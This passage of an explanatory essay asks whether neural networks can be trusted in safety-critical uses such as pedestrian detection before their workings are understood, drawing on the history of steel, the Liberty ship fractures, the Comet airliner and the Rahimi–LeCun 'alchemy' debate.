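# Can deep-learning systems be trusted in safety-critical use before their workings are understood?

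## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

In deep learning, programmers collect examples of right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program until its own answers come close to them. Nobody writes down the rules that the program should follow. The resulting programs, called neural networks, already steer cars and read medical scans, yet nobody can say in detail how one of them gets from its input to its output. People disagree about whether to rely on them where lives are at stake. One camp points out that engineers built with steel long before anyone could explain its strength, and holds that good enough testing can justify trust without an explanation. The other camp doubts that the comparison with steel applies to neural networks, and doubts that testing can rule out rare failures. The two camps often misunderstand each other because "understood", "safe" and "trust"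 can each mean several things.

A car can use a deep-learning network to detect pedestrians. A camera supplies a picture as a grid of numbers recording the colour and brightness of each point. These numbers pass through many layers of simple units ("deep" refers to the number of layers). Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own numbers, called weights, adds up the products and one more adjustable number, and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. A detector can have millions of weights. The last layer outputs a set of rectangles on the picture, each with a score between 0 and 1 for "pedestrian". Other software in the car compares each score with a threshold, and if the score is higher, it treats the rectangle as containing a person and may apply the brakes.

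The weights start as random numbers, so the network's first outputs are nonsense. To train it, people draw rectangles around the pedestrians in a large collection of pictures. The training program runs the network on these pictures and computes the loss L, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the hand-drawn rectangles. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower L, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers L, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the network's rectangles land mostly in the right places on the training pictures and, if all has gone well, on new ones, without anyone having written down what a pedestrian looks like.

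### Four meanings of "poorly understood"

Someone who calls this detector poorly understood could mean its training procedure, its weights, what each internal part does, or when it will fail. Some of these are much better understood than others.

The training procedure is no mystery. It is calculus plus repetition, and the engineers who wrote the program can state every step. (Why the procedure yields networks that work so well on new pictures is a harder question, and the theory there is incomplete.)

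Anyone who has a network's file can read its weights, but reading them explains very little. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that collects older opinions on the subject, quotes Rodvold, who wrote in 1999 that inspecting the weights tells developers little about why a certain result comes out. It also quotes Kurd's 2005 explanation that a network's behaviour is spread across its weights and links. The problem isn't limited to networks. The essay also asks whether a program of 100,000 readable logical rules would really be more transparent than a statistical model with 100,000 nodes.

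Researchers mostly do not know what the detector's internal parts do. A satisfying account might identify one group of units that responds to legs and another that responds to upright outlines, and show how the two combine into a score. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by studying their internal parts, have accounts like this for some parts of some networks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. One reason it gives is that a network represents information across many units at once, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a behaviour.

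The remaining meaning, which matters most to a person crossing the road, is that someone can examine the inside of the detector and list the pictures in which it will miss a person. Nobody can do this for a network of useful size. Bengio and colleagues say that even the developers of general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, often cannot anticipate specific failures or show that they won't occur.

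Understanding a system's parts is different from being able to predict its failures, and engineers can have either one without the other. A test on 100,000 pictures may show how often the detector misses people without showing why. An engineer might also know what most of the parts do and still not foresee a failure caused by an unusual combination of them. Whitby, whom MIRI also quotes, wrote in 1996 that we can know that a network works, and test it on a number of cases, but will typically never know exactly how it works. The first part of that claim is an observation, but the second is a prediction that interpretability researchers are trying to disprove.

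### Reliable parts and safe systems

A use is safety-critical if a failure can kill or seriously injure people. Using a network to detect pedestrians for a moving car is safety-critical, but using the same network to count shoppers in a mall is not.

Reliability is the probability that a component does what is required of it, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. If the detector finds 9,990 of 10,000 pedestrians in a daylight test, its estimated reliability is 99.9% per pedestrian, on daylight streets like those in the test. The figure is meaningless without those conditions. On this definition, a component fails only when it does not do what is required of it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say that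 the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

The requirement for a trained network is itself somewhat imprecise. "Find every pedestrian" is easy to say, but nobody can translate it into a rule about pixels, and if they could, there would be little need for a network. Developers use labelled pictures instead. Whether a person in a dinosaur costume, or a reflection of a person in a shop window, counts as a pedestrian depends on how the people who labelled the pictures marked such cases.

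Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. It is a property of the whole system in its setting, which for a car includes the brakes, the other sensors, the street and perhaps a human driver. Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Her example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. This noise was expected, so the legs had not failed. But the software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the lander crashed. Every part had met its own requirement, so making the legs or the software more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

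Conversely, a system can be safe even when one of its parts is unreliable. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology gives the example of weather prediction in aviation in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe notes that AI models give wrong forecasts, and the errors may cost money. But airlines can update the forecasts with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes of weather, so a wrong forecast need not lead to an accident.

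The distinction came from engineering experience. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), when the United States was developing the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole. System safety developed as a discipline in defence and space work, where designers kept introducing unproven technology and had little chance to learn from long experience. Engineers in nuclear power and commercial aviation had been more conservative, changing their designs slowly.

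Dobbe wrote his paper in reply to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). That report recommends system safety engineering, which considers all the parts of an AI system and the context in which it operates. Its glossary, however, defines the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition describes a model's reliability rather than its safety, and that a model cannot be safe in isolation because any claim about its safety needs a context. He seems right about that, and *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), a paper on machine learning in aircraft, likewise treats safety as largely meaningful only in a system context.

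He also cites accurate facial recognition, used maliciously, as a reliable component that does harm. This example fits less well because Leveson defines an accident as an unplanned loss, and persecution is planned.

The reliability of a network still matters, but the designer decides how much the system's safety depends on it. If a car has a radar that catches what the camera misses, a mediocre detector may be good enough. If the car relies on the detector alone to avoid pedestrians, its safety can hardly be better than the detector's reliability.

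### Trust, and trust for what

Trust is an attitude people have toward something they rely on, and that thing is trustworthy if it will in fact do what they count on it to do. A commuter whose car has braked correctly for a year may trust its detector completely, although a year of commuting contains few of the situations in which the detector might fail. Someone else may refuse to ride in a car that drives more safely than he does. People can also trust a system for the wrong reason. Bengio and colleagues note that users of general-purpose AI tend to trust confident-sounding outputs uncritically.

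Engineers call the attempt to bring the two together "assurance". The 2023 aircraft paper defines it as justified confidence that a system has the properties that make it dependable, and "justified" is the most important word in that definition. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) distinguishes whether a claim about the system is true from how confident stakeholders are in it, so they could all be confident in a false claim.

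The same framework's main claim is that the system should achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, throughout its life, while it operates within its defined scope. People ordinarily limit their trust in each other in a similar way, for example by trusting a dentist to treat their teeth but not to prepare their taxes. For the detector, the scope describes its operating conditions, meaning the situations it will meet and how often each will occur. A manufacturer might have good grounds to trust it on dry motorways by day but none to trust it on a village street at night in the snow.

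Distribution shift occurs when the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training or testing. The shift need not be dramatic to cause failures. Bengio and colleagues cite documented cases in which images were misclassified after a change in background lighting or context. The question of whether deep learning can be trusted is therefore too vague to answer unless it is asked about a particular system doing a particular job in a particular setting.

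### Mechanism and regularity

Two kinds of knowledge could support this limited kind of trust. Mechanistic understanding means knowing which internal parts and processes produce a behaviour, well enough to predict when it will change. An empirical regularity is a measured relation that predicts behaviour within known limits without explaining it.

Most engineering mixes the two, as the brakes of the same car show. A car braking as hard as the road allows stops in a distance d = v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road. The form of the equation comes from mechanics, and a physicist can explain every step. Engineers find μ by braking tyres on various surfaces, and in practice nobody calculates it from the molecules of rubber and asphalt. With μ at about 0.7, a plausible figure for dry asphalt, a car at 50 km/h stops in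 roughly 14 metres. With μ at 0.1, which is closer to ice, it needs about 98. Someone who had measured only dry roads could predict stopping distances on them very well, but would have no warning that the distances are much longer on ice.

For the pedestrian detector, a measured miss rate is an empirical regularity. An invented example of mechanistic understanding is "The score depends mainly on the units that respond to moving legs." An engineer who knew this could predict trouble with people in wheelchairs before any test had included one, which would not be possible from the miss rate alone. But the explanation could be wrong, whereas the miss rate is a fact about what the detector did. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, a paper on how engineers justify critical systems, warns of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system in detail until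 someone asks them to explain it step by step.

The dispute is about which of these kinds of knowledge safe use requires. Organisations have gone ahead without full mechanistic understanding before. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe how foam broke off the Space Shuttle's external fuel tank during launch. Engineers had known about the problem for two decades, did not fully understand it, and had failed every time they tried to fix it. At any time the Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing flight despite a potential problem that nobody had completely resolved. The paper argues that NASA could not wait for complete understanding, and that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if it were required. Foam also destroyed the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, so either side of the debate about neural networks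 could cite the case.

A third sense of "understanding" concerns a system's risks. Bloomfield generalises a principle from British nuclear regulation: the people who decide to put a system into use should understand its risks well enough to make a valid decision and answer for it. As he words it, the principle requires a grasp of hazards, assumptions and remaining doubts, but not obviously knowledge of what every part does. He also follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin in holding that useful understanding rests on models that are "true enough" for a purpose. On that view, how much understanding is enough depends on the decision, so "before their workings are understood" doesn't refer to a single point in time.

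### What could count as evidence

Older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances of this kind that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour or consistently get its task right. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already found it unclear how anyone could obtain quantitative safety guarantees. The 2026 report also finds, however, that systems have generally become more reliable. Both reports deal with general-purpose AI, for which even listing the possible uses is difficult, whereas a pedestrian detector has one task and its misses can be counted. The lack of assurances they describe is a reason to ask for reliability figures for such a detector, but it does not settle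 whether good figures are available.

To show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Bloomfield insists on both parts, because test results without an argument to organise them give no understanding, and a coherent argument without evidence is a delusion.

Evidence for trusting a neural network could come from several sources. History shows how people fared with technologies they used before they could explain them. Black-box testing checks a system's outputs for chosen inputs without using knowledge of its internals, and statistical methods measure how strongly a run of good results supports a claim about rare failures. In laboratory experiments, researchers provoke failures on purpose. Clinical trials compare patients who receive a treatment with patients who don't, and have long been used to evaluate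 drugs whose action nobody could explain. Road records show how many crashes driverless cars have had over the distance they have driven. Interpretability research examines the network's internals, and formal proof is an attempt to show mathematically that the output stays within bounds for every input in a defined set.

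## How steel was used safely before it was explained, and when it failed

Builders relied on cheap steel for almost eighty years before physicists could explain why it bends, and even longer before anyone could calculate when a cracked plate would snap. Steel is a useful case whether or not neural networks resemble it, because it has a long record of success and a few notorious failures whose causes investigators later worked out.

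Before the 1850s steel was so expensive that people used it mostly for small things such as springs, swords and cutting tools. Henry Bessemer, an English inventor, patented a cheaper process in 1856. He blew air through molten pig iron, and the oxygen burned off the excess carbon, which released enough heat to keep the metal liquid. World output rose from roughly half a million tonnes in 1870 to about 28 million in 1900, and by then people had used steel in rails, boilers, ships and bridges.

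Bessemer's process worked for him, but almost at once several ironmasters who had bought licences got brittle metal. By luck, he had used pig iron with little phosphorus, and theirs had more. His trials could not have revealed the problem because they all used the same sort of iron. Chemists soon identified phosphorus as the cause, and steelmakers switched to purer ores until Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist found a furnace lining that removed it, in the late 1870s. Neither remedy required a theory of why phosphorus makes steel brittle.

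### The late arrival of theory

A steel bar is a mass of small crystals in which the atoms sit in regular layers. When the bar bends permanently, some of these layers slide over each other. By the 1920s physicists could estimate the force needed to slide a whole layer at once, but for some metals the estimate was more than a thousand times too high. In 1934 Geoffrey Taylor, Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi independently proposed that this was because real crystals contain faults, called dislocations, where a layer of atoms stops partway through. A dislocation can move through the crystal one row at a time, which takes far less force than sliding the whole layer, just as pushing a wrinkle across a heavy carpet is easier than dragging the carpet. Nobody had seen a dislocation at the time. In 1956 Peter Hirsch and colleagues at Cambridge watched dislocations move in aluminium foil thin enough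 for an electron microscope.

The theory of cracks came from glass. In 1921 Alan Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, asked why glass breaks at a small fraction of the strength that its chemical bonds should give it. He blamed tiny cracks. When a crack lengthens, the strained material around it relaxes and releases energy, but making the new surface uses energy up. The crack runs once the release is larger than the cost, which happens at a stress of

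σ = √(2Eγ/πa),

where E is the stiffness of the material, γ the energy needed per unit area of new surface, and a half the length of the crack. A crack four times as long halves the strength. In steel, however, the metal near the tip of the crack stretches before it parts, and this takes far more energy than the new surface does. Orowan and the American physicist George Irwin adapted the theory to metals only around 1950. By then ships had broken in half.

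### What engineers used in the meantime

Engineers in 1870 already had a good theory of structures, and they could use it while knowing very little about steel. The stress in a bent beam is σ = My/I, where M is the bending moment (load times leverage), y is the distance from the middle of the beam's depth, and I is a number calculated from the shape of its cross-section. The equation holds for any material that stretches in proportion to the load and springs back, whatever its carbon content or crystal structure. Engineers therefore needed only a few laboratory measurements, such as the stress at which the steel stretches permanently and the stress at which it breaks.

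David Kirkaldy, a Scottish engineer, made a business of testing metal. He tested hundreds of bars of iron and steel for a Glasgow engineering firm, published the results in 1862, and opened a testing works in London in 1866. There he used a hydraulic machine more than 14 metres long to pull, crush or bend customers' samples until they failed. He found that the same iron could break with a stringy surface or a crystalline one, depending on how suddenly he loaded it and on the shape of the bar. A test that used only one shape and one loading speed could therefore miss a kind of fracture that another test would produce.

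Kirkaldy's machine measured strength under a single pull, but moving parts can break under loads they have carried easily thousands of times. Wilhelm Albert, a German mining administrator, had reported this in hoist chains in 1829 and found that failure depended on the load and the number of repetitions, not on an accidental overload. In 1842 an axle broke on a train near Versailles, and at least fifty people died.

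August Wöhler, an engineer on the Prussian railways, studied such failures from the 1850s to 1870. He first measured how much axles flexed on real journeys to find out what stresses to apply. Then he built machines that spun a bar while a spring pulled on its free end. With each turn, every point on the bar's surface went from tension to compression and back. He ran bars at different loads and counted the turns until they broke. Bars under lower stress lasted longer, and below a certain stress the iron and steel bars survived millions of turns.

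Later engineers drew these results as a curve of stress S against the number of cycles to failure N. Along its sloping part, S is roughly proportional to N^(−b), with b often near 0.1. If b is 0.1, reducing the stress by 10% multiplies the life of the part by (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9. A designer could choose a stress from the curve without knowing what repeated loading does to the metal. Many of Wöhler's contemporaries wrongly believed that vibration slowly turned iron into crystals, but the curve still worked. In 1903 James Ewing and John Humfrey saw under a microscope that the damage begins as fine lines of slip within the crystals, and that these lines grow into cracks. The curve described polished bars of a particular metal in dry air, and a scratch or rust could make a part fail much sooner.

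Steel could vary between batches, so careful buyers also tested what they received. An inspector would cut strips from a few plates, pull some until they broke, bend others cold, and reject the batch if the results fell outside the specification. The open-hearth furnace, which spread from the 1860s, made steel more consistent because it took hours rather than the minutes Bessemer's converter took, giving workers time to sample the melt and correct it.

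British officials remained wary of steel. The Board of Trade, which had to approve railway bridges, limited the stress in wrought iron to 5 tons per square inch and allowed no more for steel, so an engineer gained little by paying for the stronger metal. A committee recommended 6.5 tons for steel in 1877, 21 years after Bessemer's patent, and the Board accepted. The Forth Bridge in Scotland, which opened in 1890 and still carries trains, contains more than 50,000 tons of open-hearth steel.

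### What a safety factor covers

The new limit of 6.5 tons per square inch is about 100 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²), and ordinary structural steel breaks at 400 or more. A safety factor is the ratio of the load at which a part fails to the greatest load it is allowed to carry. Suppose a bar in a bridge must carry a pull of 200,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 tonnes. If the steel breaks at 400 N/mm², a bar with a cross-section of 500 mm² is only just strong enough. With a safety factor of 4, the stress must not exceed 100 N/mm², so the bar needs a cross-section of 2,000 mm², such as 40 mm by 50 mm.

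Now let several things go wrong at once. The steel is 10% weaker than the samples were, rust has eaten 10% of the cross-section, the trains are 25% heavier than planned, and because of a simplification in the calculation the real pull is another 20% higher. The factor falls to

4 × 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ (1.25 × 1.2) ≈ 2.2,

and the bar still holds. The engineer doesn't need to know which of these errors he has made, as long as they don't multiply to more than four.

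In 1878 Washington Roebling, chief engineer of the Brooklyn Bridge in New York, learned that the wire contractor had been showing inspectors good wire and then delivering wire they had rejected. Much of the rejected wire was already in the cables, and nobody could remove it. But Roebling had designed the cables to be about six times as strong as necessary, and he estimated that they were still about five times as strong as necessary. He made the contractor add some good wire and continued building.

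A safety factor works less well against an error about *how* a part fails. In 1913 Charles Inglis, a Cambridge engineer, gave Britain's naval architects a formula for the stress at the end of a notch. If a plate is under stress σ, a notch of depth a and tip radius ρ raises the stress at the tip to about σ(1 + 2√(a/ρ)). For a notch 10 mm deep with a tip radius of 0.1 mm, the stress is 21 times higher, so the 100 N/mm² in the bridge bar becomes 2,100. By this formula the bar should break at once. It normally doesn't, because ductile steel stretches a little at the tip, which blunts the notch and shifts the load to the metal around it. The factor of four therefore relied on the steel being ductile wherever there was a notch. Slowly pulling a smooth bar in a warm laboratory could not establish that.

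### The ships that broke in the cold

By the Second World War, shipyards had been building steel ships for more than sixty years, mostly by riveting the plates together. American yards then had to build merchant ships faster than German submarines could sink them, so they welded the plates instead. One yard built a Liberty ship, the standard freighter, in five days, according to an engineering case study from UNC Charlotte.

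On the night of 16 January 1943 a new tanker, the *Schenectady*, was docked in Portland, Oregon, a few days after her sea trials. The weather was calm, with the water at about 4 °C and the air at about −3 °C. She cracked across the deck and down both sides with a bang heard a mile away, and only the bottom plating held her together. *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the welding research organisation TWI, gives the calculated stress in the deck as 68 N/mm². The specification for ship steel required a strength of at least 58,000 pounds per square inch (400 N/mm²). On those figures the ship had a safety factor of about 5.9 when she broke.

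Other ships broke at sea. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Workhorse of the Fleet*, a history of the Liberty ships, describes how the *Thomas Hooker* came down hard off a large wave in March 1943. The crew heard a sound like a gunshot, found the plating cracked on both sides, and abandoned her the next day. The captain blamed a lack of ballast. The chief mate agreed, but also suspected poor steel and a hull that was too rigid. When another Liberty ship broke apart a year later, some of her crew thought a torpedo had hit her.

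The number of failures depends on how severe a fracture must be to count. A Board of Investigation, which published its final report in 1946, considered 4,694 welded merchant ships and, according to TWI, found fractures in 970, about one in five. Most of the cracks were not serious. Cushing (2016), in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality*, points out that the Board listed only 25 complete fractures of the bottom or the "strength deck" (the deck that resists most of the bending), with eight ships lost at sea and 26 people dead. UNC Charlotte gives 127 ships with "Class I" fractures, apparently a broader category of severe damage.

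Cushing, who is defending the company that built the *Schenectady*, is right that losses were rare, at about one ship in 590. But that average combines voyages through the tropics with voyages near the Arctic, and the American Bureau of Shipping notes that practically all the breaks occurred in the cold North Atlantic and North Pacific. Of about 28 Russian-flagged ships sailing near the Aleutian Islands at the beginning of 1944, six cracked badly enough to be out of service for repairs, and one of those broke in two.

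The best evidence on the steel itself comes from *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949), a US National Bureau of Standards study of pieces of plate from 60 ships. Most of the plates had a normal composition and would probably have passed the tests required at purchase, a slow pull and a cold bend. Williams and Ellinger used the Charpy test, in which a pendulum breaks a small bar with a V-shaped notch. The energy the bar absorbs shows how tough the steel is. They repeated the test at a range of temperatures and defined a plate's transition temperature as the temperature at which the bar absorbed 15 foot-pounds (about 20 joules).

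They then compared the plates in which a ship's fracture had started with those in which it had stopped. Among plates less than three-quarters of an inch thick, the average transition temperature was 44 °C where fractures started and 12 °C where they stopped. For thicker plates, the gap was 15 degrees. Apart from one plate damaged by an underwater explosion, no fracture had started in a plate with a transition temperature below about 21 °C. Most of the ships had broken between −1 °C and 4 °C. Every fracture the two men traced had begun at a notch, such as a hatch corner or a faulty weld.

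This was not a controlled experiment. The results for the different groups overlapped, and nobody knew the forces on each plate when it broke. All the steel came from damaged ships, so it is hard to tell how much equally brittle steel was in ships that had no trouble. One pair of plates comes closer to a fair comparison. A crack started in a bad weld between them and ran into one, leaving the other intact. When tested at the temperature of the accident, the broken plate absorbed 13.0 foot-pounds and the intact one 25.4.

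The purchase tests used neither cold nor notched samples, and the missing notch may have mattered more. In notched tests at 21 °C, none of the plates in which fractures had started absorbed more than 15.2 foot-pounds, so an inspector could have picked them out without chilling the samples. A strict limit would have been expensive in wartime, since half of the 72 plates with fairly complete data had transition temperatures above 24 °C. Williams and Ellinger looked for a cheaper sign of brittleness in the steel's chemistry but did not find a reliable one. Requiring at least 1.8 times as much manganese as carbon would have rejected 24 of the 36 worse plates, but also 12 of the 36 better ones.

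Shipyard work could also make steel more brittle after it had passed its tests. Cutting a plate with a flame lowered the energy the steel absorbed near the cut edge by up to 48%. When the Bureau stretched one steel by just 2% and aged it, its transition temperature rose from 19 °C to 44 °C.

In Britain, the Cambridge metallurgist Constance Tipper began work on the fractures in 1943. She had earlier studied the deformation of metal crystals with Geoffrey Taylor, who went on to propose dislocations. She showed that the fault lay in the steel rather than the welding, which many people had suspected. Her main finding, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Constance Tipper*, was that below a critical temperature steel changes from ductile fracture, in which it stretches first, to brittle fracture, in which it snaps. She also developed a test on notched steel that, according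 to Magnificent Women, predicts which kind of fracture will occur at the temperature of use.

Phyllis Hetzel's *Obituary* in The Independent calls Tipper the first to discern why the Liberty ships broke. That seems to conflict with Ellinger's May 1943 report, which already blamed notches together with steel that was sensitive to them in the cold. The explanation "the steel, not the welding" is also incomplete. UNC Charlotte reports that the official investigation attributed 25% of 2,504 fractures to bad workmanship alone, 55% to bad design, and the rest to both. The Board concluded that a fracture needs both a notch and a steel that cannot tolerate one, which would make these findings compatible. In 1949 the Ship Structure Committee, the American body that continued the research, wrote that later accidents had given no reason to amend the Board's conclusions.

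Welding also let cracks spread further. In a riveted ship, a crack usually stopped at the edge of a plate because the next plate was a separate piece of metal. Welding joined the plates into one, so the crack could keep going. The same quality of steel had been acceptable in riveted ships, and nobody seems to have realised how much the seams had protected them. By August 1943 the Bureau had suggested restoring some barriers to cracks. Shipyards cut long slots in the deck or the upper side plating, covered them with riveted straps, and rounded the hatch corners. According to UNC Charlotte, no ship with these anti-fracture devices failed before the end of the war. The yards knew enough to stop most of the cracks while the metallurgists still had years of work to do.

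The rules for buying steel took longer to change. Williams and Ellinger recommended in 1949 that specifications include some measure of sensitivity to notches, and Cambridge University Engineering Department says that people did not realise the full implications of Tipper's work until the 1950s. By the early 1950s, engineers were using the temperature at which a Charpy bar absorbs 20 joules as a guide to when brittle fracture could start. But TWI explains that when steelmakers changed the alloying, grain size or heat treatment, the critical temperature corresponded to a higher energy, so no single figure worked for every steel. The Ship Structure Committee was still paying for research on cracks in 1990, when it published *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation*.

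The ships broke more because steel buyers did not use what specialists already knew than because nobody understood steel. The Charpy test was about forty years old. Ellinger's 1943 report described most hot-rolled steels as sensitive to notches at low temperatures, as if this were common knowledge among metallurgists. There had also been a warning, since Newnham College's *Constance Tipper (NC 1912)* mentions an earlier bridge failure of the same kind, presumably the welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium that collapsed in 1938. Dislocation theory had existed since 1934, but it would not have helped a shipyard predict which hatch corner would crack. Testing notched samples at the right temperature would have helped far more. But someone had to suspect that notches and cold were dangerous together before asking for that test, and decades of riveted ships had given buyers little reason to.

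### The Comet

The fuselage of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, was made of aluminium alloy rather than steel, and it failed for a different reason. Unlike most steels, the alloy will eventually break if loaded enough times, even at low stress. Because the Comet flew high, its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside. Each flight inflated the fuselage and let it relax again, the kind of repeated loading that Wöhler had studied.

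De Havilland knew about fatigue and tested for it. Its engineers designed the cabin to withstand two and a half times the working pressure, and inflated a test section to twice the working pressure. In 1953, about a year after the aircraft entered service, they put this section through simulated flights. It cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 pressurisations, which seemed more than enough.

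On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba after about 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of modifications to cover every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, on 8 April, a second Comet broke up near Naples after about 900 pressurised flights, killing all 21 people on board. The modifications had been guesses and had not dealt with the actual cause.

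The Royal Aircraft Establishment then put a whole Comet into a tank and pumped water in and out of its cabin to imitate flights. Water hardly compresses, so a burst does much less damage than it would with air. The fuselage failed after about 3,060 pressurisations, including some 1,230 in earlier service, and the crack had started at the corner of a window opening. The investigators estimated that the stress there reached around 70% of the metal's breaking strength on a normal flight. The average stress across the skin was much lower, and the generous safety factor on pressure had not shown that the window corners were safe.

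De Havilland's test section had lasted six times as long because of the earlier test, which had inflated it to twice the working pressure and permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched parts, offsetting some of the tension in every later cycle. The aircraft that carried passengers had never been overloaded this way, so the engineers' count of cycles, though correct, overstated how long those aircraft would last.

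A redesigned Comet with a stronger fuselage entered service in 1958. Manufacturers afterwards used separate airframes for overload and fatigue tests. They also began to design fuselages assuming that cracks would occur, adding straps and frames to stop them from spreading, much as riveted straps had done on the Liberty ships.

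## Whether the steel precedent applies to neural networks

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and said in his speech that the field had become alchemy. The comparison was partly a compliment, since he credited alchemists with discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*. But alchemists had also believed they could make gold, and later scientists had to dismantle 2,000 years of their theories. Rahimi thought machine-learning researchers were in a similar position because they often couldn't say why their methods worked. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services. But researchers were now building systems that govern health care, and he wanted those to rest on verifiable knowledge.

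Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had pioneered the kind of network that cars now use to read images, replied the next day. *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* called the comparison insulting and wrong. LeCun wrote that engineers' inventions have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He said the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He explained that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training would converge on a good answer. He thought criticising the field for its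 missing theory was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who began its theory decades later.

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important because they fix immediate problems. He said the problem was more with teaching than with theory, and asked for simple experiments and theorems that newcomers could learn from. According to Synced, LeCun replied that simple theorems about neural networks might not exist, just as nobody has a general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract each other. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from the same month, praises several of LeCun's points but adds that he was arguing against something Rahimi hadn't said.

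Rahimi and LeCun were arguing about how researchers should work. Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed methods that included deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether the rest still works. That is good practice, but it wouldn't settle whether to let a network drive a car. LeCun was defending the right to invent things before explaining them, which inventors can often do without putting anyone at risk. Only two of his examples, the steam engine and the aeroplane, regularly put lives at stake.

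Steel is a fairer test of LeCun's argument than the telescope, because lives depended on steel and investigators recorded how it failed. His list doesn't include it, and the better-known defenders of deep learning don't seem to have built a case on it, though people bring up steel and the broken ships in informal arguments online.

The complaint has outlived the exchange. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review (2024) that the recipes for large models are "more alchemy than chemistry". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) quotes Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, who compares the work to growing a tomato plant that one waters and weeds without knowing how it works. (Farmers fed people for thousands of years on those terms.)

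LeCun has since made a claim that does concern lives, about automatic emergency braking. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he credits the technology to convolutional networks, the image-reading neural networks he pioneered, and says it has become mandatory in Europe and reduced frontal collisions by 40 percent. The study in his footnote dates from 2015, years before the European requirement, and concerns low-speed braking in rear-end crashes. Early low-speed systems such as Volvo's detected the car ahead with a laser sensor, not a neural network. A measured drop in crashes from a technology nobody can explain would be excellent evidence for his side, but this study shows only that automatic braking works.

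He isn't confident in every network, either. In the same interview he says that developers can train a chatbot on the common questions, but that there is always a "long tail" of other questions, where a system that had seemed amazingly smart produces nonsense.

### The argument in steps

The argument from steel goes roughly like this:

1. People rightly relied on steel before anyone knew its mechanism.
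2. Tests, experience and safety margins justified that reliance.
3. Engineers can get the same kinds of evidence for neural networks.
4. So a lack of mechanistic understanding is no bar, by itself, to relying on a network.

Several writers accept a similar conclusion without relying on the steel precedent. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on opaque methods in astronomy, holds that people may come to trust a method without understanding how it works. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and recommends testing a network on examples it was not trained on and checking how well it handles disturbances. *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (2023) describes a similar view, which Durán and Formanek call computational reliabilism, that scientists can trust a procedure because it has produced mostly good results in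 many applications. That may be enough for a scientist who can check a surprising result in another way, but it is a low standard for a safety-critical system such as a car's brakes.

The words "by itself" limit the conclusion. It rules out only the view that no amount of testing could be enough without an explanation. Someone could accept the conclusion and still reject every network on the market for lack of evidence.

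### Whether people were right to rely on steel

LeCun's list contains only technologies that worked, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely the next unexplained technology is to work. As a hypothetical example, suppose inventors try 1,000 devices that nobody can explain, and 50 turn out safe and useful. They also try 10 that somebody can explain, and 8 of those succeed. Then 50 of the 58 successes, or 86%, came before their theory, and "almost always preceded" is a fair description. Yet an unexplained device had a 5% chance of success, compared with 80% for an explained one. A complete list would also include failures such as alchemists' elixirs containing mercury, which probably killed several Chinese emperors. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* is sympathetic to LeCun and adds that people sailed ships for millennia before anyone had equations for the flow of water,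 but it also warns that alchemists overpromised.

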